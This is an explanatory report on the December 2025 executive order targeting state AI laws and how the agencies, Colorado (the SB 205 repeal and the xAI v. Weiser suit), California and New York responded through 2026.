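# How states and politicians responded to the 2025 White House order against state AI laws

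## What the December 2025 order told federal agencies to do to state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The United States had no general federal AI statute, and states had begun to pass their own. Colorado had passed legislation on discrimination by automated systems, California on the companies that build the largest models, and many other states on chatbots, faked images and child safety.

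An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or an agency rule authorized by one. Trump turned to the agencies after Congress had twice declined to act.

### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws. Senate Republicans changed it to a funding condition that required states to agree not to regulate AI if they wanted a share of new federal broadband money. Some Republicans still objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill. There was less opposition than the vote suggests, because supporters of the moratorium, including its chief sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, voted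 to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

House Republican leaders tried again late in the year by seeking to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December because they lacked the votes. By then a draft executive order was circulating. The trade news site Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported on 19 November that the AI news site Transformer had posted a leaked copy. Under the draft, states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some broadband money. That clause appears almost word for word in the signed order.

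### The tools

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) commits the country to AI dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI." It targets state laws that conflict with this policy.

Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The suits could rest on the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce, on preemption by existing federal regulations, or on any other ground on which the Attorney General judged a law unlawful. LawAI, a legal think tank, reads the last option as covering any other legal basis the department can come up with. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force one day before the deadline. Her memo of 9 January, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeats the grounds for suit and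 draws the members from the department's senior offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division, but it doesn't name any state or law.

The order left the choice of targets largely to the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce had to publish an evaluation of state AI laws by 11 March 2026, identifying the "onerous" ones and those suitable for referral to the Task Force. The order doesn't define "onerous", but it requires the list to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways the Constitution forbids. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination is the only state law the order singles out. S&P Global (2026) reported in early March that the evaluation would guide the Task Force's lawsuits.

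The order also used broadband funding to put pressure on states. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. In June 2025 the administration dropped the program's preference for fiber and told states to favor the cheapest bids, which left roughly half the money not needed for construction. States had expected to use these "non-deployment funds" for things like training workers and helping people get online. The order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, to declare states on the Commerce list ineligible for them, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

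For other discretionary grants, the order only tells agencies to determine whether they may require states not to pass conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

The order also gave tasks to two independent regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides a state law requiring changes to truthful AI outputs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The FCC's 90-day period starts only when Commerce publishes its list. The broadband penalty also depends on that list, but the Task Force can sue without it.

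Finally, Trump asked two White House advisers to draft legislation preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The draft must exempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers may add other exemptions.

These exemptions apply only to "the legislative recommendation" and do not limit the lawsuits. The order's sections on litigation, the Commerce list and grants contain nothing similar, and neither does Bondi's memo. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) describes child safety protections as exempt from "federal preemption efforts", which is broader than the order's text. The administration may well choose to leave a child safety law alone, but the order does not require it to.

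### The case for one national rule

The administration argues that a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, and that building a separate version for each state is expensive, if it is possible at all. The strictest large state can therefore end up setting the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. Fifty sets of rules also burden start-ups most, because a small firm needs much the same legal work as a large one and has less revenue to pay for it. The order adds that some states are pushing companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that delay matters because the country is in a race with foreign adversaries.

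The order presents its goal as a national standard that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyright and safeguards communities. Until Congress enacts one, the order calls for action against the "most onerous" state laws.

Defenders of the state laws say Congress should pass a replacement first, because if a court strikes down a state law before then, the people it covered have no equivalent protection. The argument for uniformity is strong when states make conflicting demands on how developers train and test a model, but weaker when they regulate how a local employer or insurer uses one. States have long regulated employment and insurance differently, and national companies cope with the differences.

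### What the law allows

A policy argument, however good, does not by itself override a state statute. The Constitution places federal laws and treaties above state law, but the order is only a presidential instruction to agencies. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes, as ZwillGen noted a week after the signing. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no enforceable rights against the federal government and must operate within existing law, so a company that stopped complying with a state law could not rely on the order as a defense.

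The administration could win in court by showing that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute. The two conflict when nobody can obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Because Congress has not passed a general AI statute, the administration has to show a conflict with older federal laws.

The FTC has made the most developed attempt. In a proposed policy statement of July 2026, it reasoned that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate, objective answers, so a company that secretly steers its system toward an ideological goal deceives them (FTC, 2026). On this reasoning, a state law that forces such steering would require deception, and federal law would override it where the two conflict. The commission gave Colorado's law as its example.

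However, a company can usually avoid deceiving users by disclosing what it does. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the FTC accepts truthful, prominent disclosure as a way to avoid liability. A developer could then follow a state's discrimination rules, tell its users so, and comply with both state and federal law. The firm suggests the FTC might reply that state pressure produces distortions too intricate to disclose properly, and so obstructs the federal ban on deception even where a developer could obey both laws. No court had tested the theory when the firm wrote.

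TechFreedom, a technology policy group, sent its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) in March, before the proposal appeared. The letter argues from the text of the FTC Act, whose section on deception "by its terms, preempts no state law". The traditional reading leaves state consumer laws in force unless they cannot coexist with the Act. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agreed with the FTC that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and that the law can hold companies to those statements. Inferring preemption from this is much harder to defend, because a policy statement announces how an agency reads a law and adds nothing to it.

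A challenge to a state AI law under the dormant Commerce Clause needs no federal statute. This court-made doctrine bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it. Judges nearly always strike down laws that favor local firms over out-of-state ones, but state AI laws generally treat both alike. To defeat an even-handed law, a challenger has to show that its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit, which courts seldom find.

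*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, also weakens the order's complaint that states regulate beyond their borders. Pork producers had challenged a California law that bars the sale of meat from tightly confined pigs, wherever farmers raise them. The Court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate in other states. A suit against an AI law would need to show either that the law imposes heavy costs for little benefit or that it directly regulates transactions that take place wholly outside the state.

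Other constitutional claims depend on the particular law. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, so it is an obvious basis for challenging disclosure and reporting rules, but courts give states more leeway when they require businesses to publish plain facts about their products. Arnold & Porter expects companies to use the same amendment against the administration, arguing that designing a model involves editorial judgment and that an FTC campaign against "ideological" outputs would punish some views and chill others.

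Grant conditions avoid the question of preemption, because a state can keep its law and forgo the money. But Congress holds the power to spend, so an agency may add only the conditions that a statute permits. The Supreme Court also requires conditions to be clear when a state accepts the money, related to the program's purpose, and not coercive. This is probably why Trump told NTIA to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband construction. Without such a link, the condition would look unrelated to the grant.

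Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees NTIA, attacked the plan in a letter of 10 March, quoted in Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. "Executive orders issued by the President do not supersede federal law," he wrote, adding that they gave NTIA no power to impound money Congress had appropriated. In *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025), the law firm Cooley had already warned investors that NTIA had not sent Congress its June 2025 changes to the BEAD program, though the Congressional Review Act requires it, and that the AI condition added to the risk of disruption.

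### What the agencies delivered

Bondi met her deadline, but the three tasks due on 11 March were all late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that the agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced any of them. The FTC produced its proposal in July, by a vote of 2 to 0, and took comments until the end of that month.

As far as public reporting shows, Commerce had still not published its list in the autumn. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, from 3 September, says future guidance will name the ineligible states. The consultancy Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) also says it is unclear how Commerce would enforce the threat. Without a list, the FCC's deadline has not begun to run.

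NTIA has repeatedly delayed its broadband guidance. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that the agency postponed it on 6 March to review comments and hear from state officials. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that the guidance would take two more months. Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026) reported in late June that he had not met that timeline. Lutnick had testified in February that the money would go to the states and not back to the Treasury.

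In September NTIA decided to spend part of the remaining $21 billion, which the order threatens to withhold from states, on homes and businesses that the first round had missed. It would settle other uses once it knew the cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) gives a timetable of up to 97 days to refine the lists of locations, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal review, which could run into June 2027. An outside estimate put the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, but NTIA's tentative count of locations was about half the count used in that estimate.

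So by the end of September 2026, no state had lost broadband money because of an AI law. Every state was still waiting for the guidance, including those with no AI law. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported on 30 September that six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, had written to demand it.

The request for legislation moved faster, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. Under the framework, states could no longer regulate the development of AI models or penalize developers for other people's unlawful use of them. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning power over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial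 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet from June, calls the framework "comprehensive". Axios described it as four pages long and closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan, which left Congress to write the statute.

Members of Congress produced competing drafts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered one from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another, which Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on a Reuters report. It would override state laws, but it would also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, which is much more regulation than "minimally burdensome" suggests. News From The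 States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by 28 September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

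## Colorado: the law the order named and the lawsuit against it

The December 2025 order singled out only one state law, Colorado's AI Act (SB 205), which never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. The legislature postponed it and then repealed it in May 2026. In the weeks before the repeal, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit.

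### What SB 205 required

SB 205 applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's job, education, loan, housing, insurance or health care. Developers who build such systems and "deployers" who use them, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The statute defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people on the basis of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

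The federal objection is mostly to the word "impact" in SB 205, which covered differences in both treatment and impact. A hiring system that gives women lower scores because they are women, for example, treats them differently. But a system that has no information about applicants' sex may still reject more women if it penalizes gaps in employment, which is a difference in impact.

Trump's order claimed that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results", as quoted in the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The reasoning is that if accurate predictions differ between two groups, a company that has to even out the results must make its predictions less accurate. But a system that ranks job applicants is often imitating past hiring decisions rather than reporting facts, and if those decisions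 were biased, correcting the bias can make the ranking more accurate.

### A split among Colorado Democrats

Democrats held the governorship, the attorney general's office and the legislature, but they disagreed about both the law and federal intervention. The sponsors of SB 205, Representative Brianna Titone and Senator Robert Rodriguez, dismissed the order. Attorney General Phil Weiser called the law "really problematic" in August 2025, but he opposed federal preemption and wanted Colorado's legislature to fix the law.

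Polis's position was closer to the administration's. He had signed the bill with "reservations", warning that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation, and in 2025 he supported the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI quotes both the governor and the attorney general at length and tells the court that they had acknowledged the law was "fundamentally flawed".

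### xAI's complaint

xAI sued Weiser in the federal district court in Denver on 9 April 2026, less than three months before SB 205 was due to take effect on 30 June. The company makes the chatbot Grok. It argued that Grok counted as high-risk because recruiters can use it to screen resumes and mortgage brokers to process applications, and that each violation could cost $20,000.

The complaint made four kinds of constitutional argument:

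- Under the First Amendment, xAI argued that the law would force it to change what Grok says to suit Colorado's views on race and fairness, and that the disclosure rules compelled further speech.
- Under the dormant Commerce Clause, it objected that the law reached any AI system affecting a single Colorado resident, wherever the developer worked. xAI has no offices in the state. It added that the cost of retraining models nationwide far outweighed any local benefit.
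- Under the Due Process Clause, it called terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" too vague to follow.
- Under the Equal Protection Clause, it attacked an exemption in the law for efforts to increase diversity.

The speech claim is least convincing for the uses that made Grok high-risk. A rule about how an employer's software scores resumes regulates a hiring decision, which is very different from regulating what a chatbot may tell its users about racial justice. The claim is more convincing for a general-purpose model, because retraining it to score resumes differently may also change its answers to everyone else.

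### The Justice Department joins

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to intervene in the suit as a party with its own claims. Weiser did not oppose the request, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. According to the docket in Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the United States to join an equal protection case once the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance, and the Acting Attorney General had certified this one.

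The department's complaint relied only on equal protection and left out the Commerce Clause and preemption, the two theories the order had named first. This may be partly because the statute the department used to intervene requires an equal protection claim, and because xAI was already arguing the Commerce Clause point. The order also allowed suits against state laws that were illegal for other reasons, so the intervention was within its terms.

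It is less clear whether the AI Litigation Task Force was behind the Justice Department's decision to join the lawsuit. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's announcement did not mention the Task Force. The department did not immediately answer when Axios asked about the connection (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The order's influence is easier to see, because the department's complaint cited the administration's AI policy and made the same accusation against the Colorado law as the order did.

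### The equal protection argument

The Equal Protection Clause bars a state from treating people differently by race unless the state has a compelling reason and uses narrowly tailored means. The test for distinctions by sex is somewhat easier to meet. SB 205 did not require anyone to favor one race over another, so the department had to show that the law would have this effect in practice.

The department's argument began with liability for unintended disparities. A company can find these only by comparing its system's results across groups. If it finds a gap, it must act or risk a penalty, and the department said companies would adjust their systems until results were equal across groups. Where places are limited, as in hiring or college admissions, raising one group's chances lowers another's. The company would then be discriminating on purpose because the state had pressured it to.

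The best reply relies on the word "unlawful" in the statute's definition. Under federal employment law, a statistical gap alone does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer can defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business, and the worker must then show that a less discriminatory alternative was available. If SB 205 borrowed this standard, it did not require equal results. A company could often comply without classifying anyone by race, by dropping a criterion that predicts nothing useful, such as zip code, for all applicants. The Supreme Court has upheld this kind of liability under federal housing law, but warned that it must not push companies into quotas.

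In its complaint, the department answered part of this by stressing that deployers would have to correct their systems "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". A cautious company might well remove disparities that a court would have allowed, and it might use race to do so. The Supreme Court has not decided whether liability for unintended disparities can itself violate equal protection, and its recent decisions on race have been strict. The argument was therefore serious, but it depended on predicting how companies would respond to a law that nobody had yet enforced.

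The department's second claim, about the diversity exemption, was weaker. The Justice Department's (2026) press release described a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms designed to advance 'diversity'", but the statute's wording was narrower. It exempted systems whose sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Inviting more people to apply is different from choosing among them, and all other civil rights laws would still have applied to conduct exempt from SB 205. The department could reply that outreach aimed at one race also treats people differently. Titone told Government Technology that the law did the opposite of promoting discrimination.

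### Who halted enforcement

News accounts differ on how enforcement stopped. Government Technology reported that a federal judge had put it on hold. *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* (Cole) reported that Weiser agreed to stop and that no court had told him to.

On 24 April, Weiser and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend the case and temporarily stay enforcement. The law firm Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes their motion, in which Weiser said he did not intend to enforce SB 205, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it. The United States filed its own version of the joint motion the same day. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted that version on 27 April, which made the agreement binding.

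Chung's order bars Weiser from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI has not yet requested the injunction and must do so within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final rules. No judge has found SB 205 unconstitutional or heard argument on the question.

The order also covers any law "replacing or amending" SB 205 that the legislature passed in the same session, so it applies to SB 189, which Polis signed 17 days later. Cooper and colleagues described the pause as protecting xAI, but the order's text does not limit the ban on enforcement to xAI. Other companies might still struggle to rely on the order because they are not parties to the case.

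### SB 189 compared with SB 205

SB 189 focuses on telling people how a company used an automated system to make a decision about them and letting them contest the decision. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes the change as a move from a broad anti-discrimination framework to a narrower one centered on transparency. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) details the new duties in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, and the Colorado Department of Law's summary (2026) agrees on the main ones.

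| | SB 205 (2024, repealed) | SB 189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Automated technology that "materially influences" such a decision |
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty of care; existing discrimination law applies, and developers and deployers share liability according to fault |
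| Developers | Describe the system and its discrimination risks to deployers; publish how they manage those risks; report known risks to the attorney general | Tell deployers about intended uses, known limits, types of training data and proper use |
| Deployers' internal controls | Risk-management program, annual impact assessments and annual reviews | Record-keeping; no required risk program or impact assessment |
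| Before a decision | Notify the person | Notify the person |
| After an unfavorable decision | Give reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible | Explain within 30 days in plain language; allow correction of data and "meaningful human review" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix a violation until 2030, unless it is knowing or repeated |

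Under SB 189, someone turned down for a loan keeps most of the individual rights that SB 205 would have given. The largest loss is companies' duty to look for discrimination before it harms anyone. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation but can't see how the system treated thousands of others, and a pattern of discrimination often shows up only in that comparison. For companies, SB 189 removes the most expensive paperwork and the duty that both xAI and the department had attacked.

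The new law still worries businesses. Weiser's office proposed rules in August and revised them in October. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected that parts of the draft go beyond the statute and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

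### How far the lawsuit caused the repeal

The lawsuit may have prompted the repeal, though the timing alone does not prove it. When xAI filed its complaint, nobody had introduced a bill to amend SB 205 in the 2026 session. Polis signed the repeal 35 days after the filing and 20 days after the Justice Department intervened.

But Colorado's leaders had been trying to change the law almost since its passage. In June 2024 Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez jointly promised to revise it. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and several other Democrats asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027, which is when SB 189 takes effect. Polis called a special session that August partly to deal with the law, but legislators could agree only on a delay to 30 June 2026. A task force Polis had set up was working on a replacement by late 2025, and a draft was ready in March 2026, before xAI sued. In late April the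 Miami Herald (2026) reported that legislation was expected within days.

The joint motion also makes it less clear that the lawsuit forced the repeal. Weiser and xAI cited the legislature's efforts to change the law as a reason for pausing the case. After Weiser promised not to enforce SB 205, the June deadline mattered less, so legislators who wanted to keep negotiating could do so more easily.

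The suit may still have helped legislators reach a deal. Earlier attempts had failed, and SB 205's defenders now faced a potentially expensive case against the federal government over a law that their own attorney general disliked. Without evidence from the negotiations, it is hard to say how much this mattered. Most likely, Colorado would have narrowed SB 205 in 2026 anyway, and the lawsuit added some pressure at the end. The legislature continued to regulate AI. In the same month, it passed a chatbot safety law that requires operators to estimate users' ages and have procedures for responding to talk of suicide.

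Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC was still citing SB 205 in July, two months after its repeal.

### Where the litigation stands

*xAI v. Weiser* remains open, but the only activity on the docket between Chung's order and mid-November 2026 was a lawyer's withdrawal. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the office must adopt its rules before 1 January 2027. If it does, xAI's deadline to seek an injunction will fall in January at the latest. By then Weiser will be leaving office, and his successor will take over the case.

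xAI would also have to amend its complaint, which attacks a law that no longer exists. The vagueness and Commerce Clause claims could be adapted to SB 189, and the company could argue that the new notices compel speech. The department's equal protection case is much harder to carry over, because the repeal removed both the duty of care and the diversity exemption on which it depended.

xAI has sued two other states. In December 2025 it challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. xAI objected that this compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. The district court refused a preliminary injunction, and xAI's appeal was pending in late April 2026.

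The Minnesota case concerns a ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photos. The ban passed the state senate unanimously and the house with one vote against. xAI sued on 27 July, days before the ban took effect, arguing that it was an overbroad restriction on speech. In August the Justice Department backed the company with a statement of interest, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a filing gives the court the government's views without making the government a party to the case.

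The Minnesota judge denied an injunction on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reason was that xAI had waited about three months after the law's enactment to sue. The judge also found no irreparable harm, and did not assess whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court blocked the law on 2 October while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) says the court did so in one sentence, without giving reasons. This is the only one of the three cases in which a court has stopped a state law over the state's objection.

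In these cases, xAI had filed three suits, and the federal government had joined one and supported another. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called the Colorado intervention the administration's first court action against state AI regulation. According to public reporting, the Justice Department had not itself sued any state over an AI law by mid-November.

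No state appears to have sued over the order either. State attorneys general have sued the administration on many other subjects, and the October entries in the Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Ongoing court cases and litigation* include cases on money laundering rules and immigration arrests in courthouses. The order gives them less to challenge because a state must show a concrete injury before a federal court will hear its case, and the order's funding penalties remain unused.

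## California, New York and other states that kept passing AI laws

On 12 December 2025, the day after Trump signed the order, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave a similar reason for not suing yet. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) quotes him: "we don't sue until there's action that we can take." His office had already sued the administration 49 times that year.

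### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom said that Trump and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, were "running a con". He promised to keep "implementing common sense safeguards", according to Governing's *States Plan to Continue Regulating AI, Despite Trump's Order* (2025), but did not threaten a lawsuit. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has written several of the state's AI bills, called the order "a dangerous attack on states' constitutional authority".

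State Senator Josh Becker expected the order to cause "massive confusion in the industry". He could not tell whether its child safety exemption covered a chatbot law he had co-written, because only part of that law concerned children. The exemption does not limit lawsuits, so the Justice Department could challenge any part of the law.

California had more at stake than any other state. It passed 42 AI laws in a decade, the most in the country, according to Stanford researchers, and it is home to Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) lists recent laws that federal agencies might challenge, including one that stops AI companies from blaming the technology itself when sued over harm, one that restricts pricing algorithms, and the training-data law that xAI challenged in court that month.

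The Markup reports that up to $1.8 billion in broadband money is at stake. That probably overstates the risk, because California had already committed much of it to specific projects, and the order threatens only the rest.

The most obvious target was SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A company that meets these duties may still release a model it considers dangerous.

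A challenge to SB 53 would probably start with its disclosure rules. In March, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) described the California and New York laws on frontier models as the most likely first targets. The Justice Department went to court over Colorado's law instead.

In June 2026, California's legislature was still advancing AI bills. One would stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers, and another would tighten the state's chatbot rules, according to Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026), an Associated Press survey of the states.

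### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wanted to go further than California and bar companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill. She could negotiate its terms before signing, because a New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments.

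On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would sign an order within days. On 9 December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul sent the sponsors of the state's RAISE Act a version that replaced their whole text with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Trump signed his order on 11 December. Hochul and the legislature then reached a compromise, and she signed the RAISE Act on 19 December and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

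Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions in detail.

| | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release | No ban on release |
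| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight | State homeland security division | No similar power to write new rules | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with broad power to write rules |

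The final law's main duties depend on revenue, as the first row shows, so they do not apply to a start-up that has raised billions from investors and trained a powerful model but earns very little. The compromise also dropped a clause on "distillation", in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one. The sponsors had included the clause to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

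Hochul had first proposed California's 15-day deadline and a $1 million limit on all fines. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened, and a dedicated office. Developers' fees pay for that office. The final law is weaker than California's in one respect, because it has no whistleblower protections of its own.

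When Trump announced the order, Bores said it showed that "Big Tech billionaires are the ones who are really in charge" and urged New York to fight back. He treated the compromise as a win, telling City & State that the sponsors had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

### Why Hochul weakened the bill

In *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), published four days after the signing, the law firm DLA Piper predicted that some officials would shelve or modify AI bills because of the order, and gave Hochul's rewrite as a possible first case. The firm dates the rewrite to 11 December, while Axios dates it to 9 December. Even if the earlier date is correct, the order could still have influenced Hochul, because a draft had leaked in November and Trump had announced the order the day before she sent her version.

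WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025) reports that Hochul acknowledged on 8 December that the order was now part of her decision-making, though this is the reporter's paraphrase. In the remarks the article quotes, she said it would be "devastating" if Washington took away states' power to protect their citizens, and she did not mention weakening the bill.

Caution about the order doesn't easily explain Hochul's wording. DLA Piper notes that the leaked draft criticized SB 53 and the signed version did not. On 9 December, Hochul probably couldn't have known the criticism would be removed, and copying a law the White House had just attacked would have been an odd way to keep New York out of trouble. After Trump signed the order, she also agreed to a stricter bill than she had proposed.

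Industry had been campaigning against the bill for months. By June 2025, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was buying ads against it, and the group's Google ads alone appeared more than six million times, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were concentrating their New York lobbying on bills like this one, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported a week before the rewrite. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Conway opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC had publicly called for it to be more like California's law.

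The fundraising alone is weak evidence that donations influenced Hochul. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Bores had held an event that raised $250,000 for Hochul, and that her spokesperson denied that donations influence her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had privately requested, because the group preferred some of the legislature's wording.

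Hochul gave consistency as her reason. In her signing memo, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She also spoke of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, had earlier made the same case to WSKG, saying that matching laws in New York and California would create "a de facto national standard" because every major tech company operates in both states.

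This reason is compatible with the lobbying, since the companies wanted New York to match California. They already had to obey SB 53, so a copy would add few new obligations. Industry pressure to adopt California's text therefore best explains Hochul's proposal. The order may have made that text more attractive, because having nearly the same rules in two large states helps answer complaints about a patchwork. But no public evidence suggests that she would have signed the legislature's version if Trump had done nothing. Dayen concluded, more gloomily, that federal preemption may become unnecessary if states adopt the industry's preferred wording themselves.

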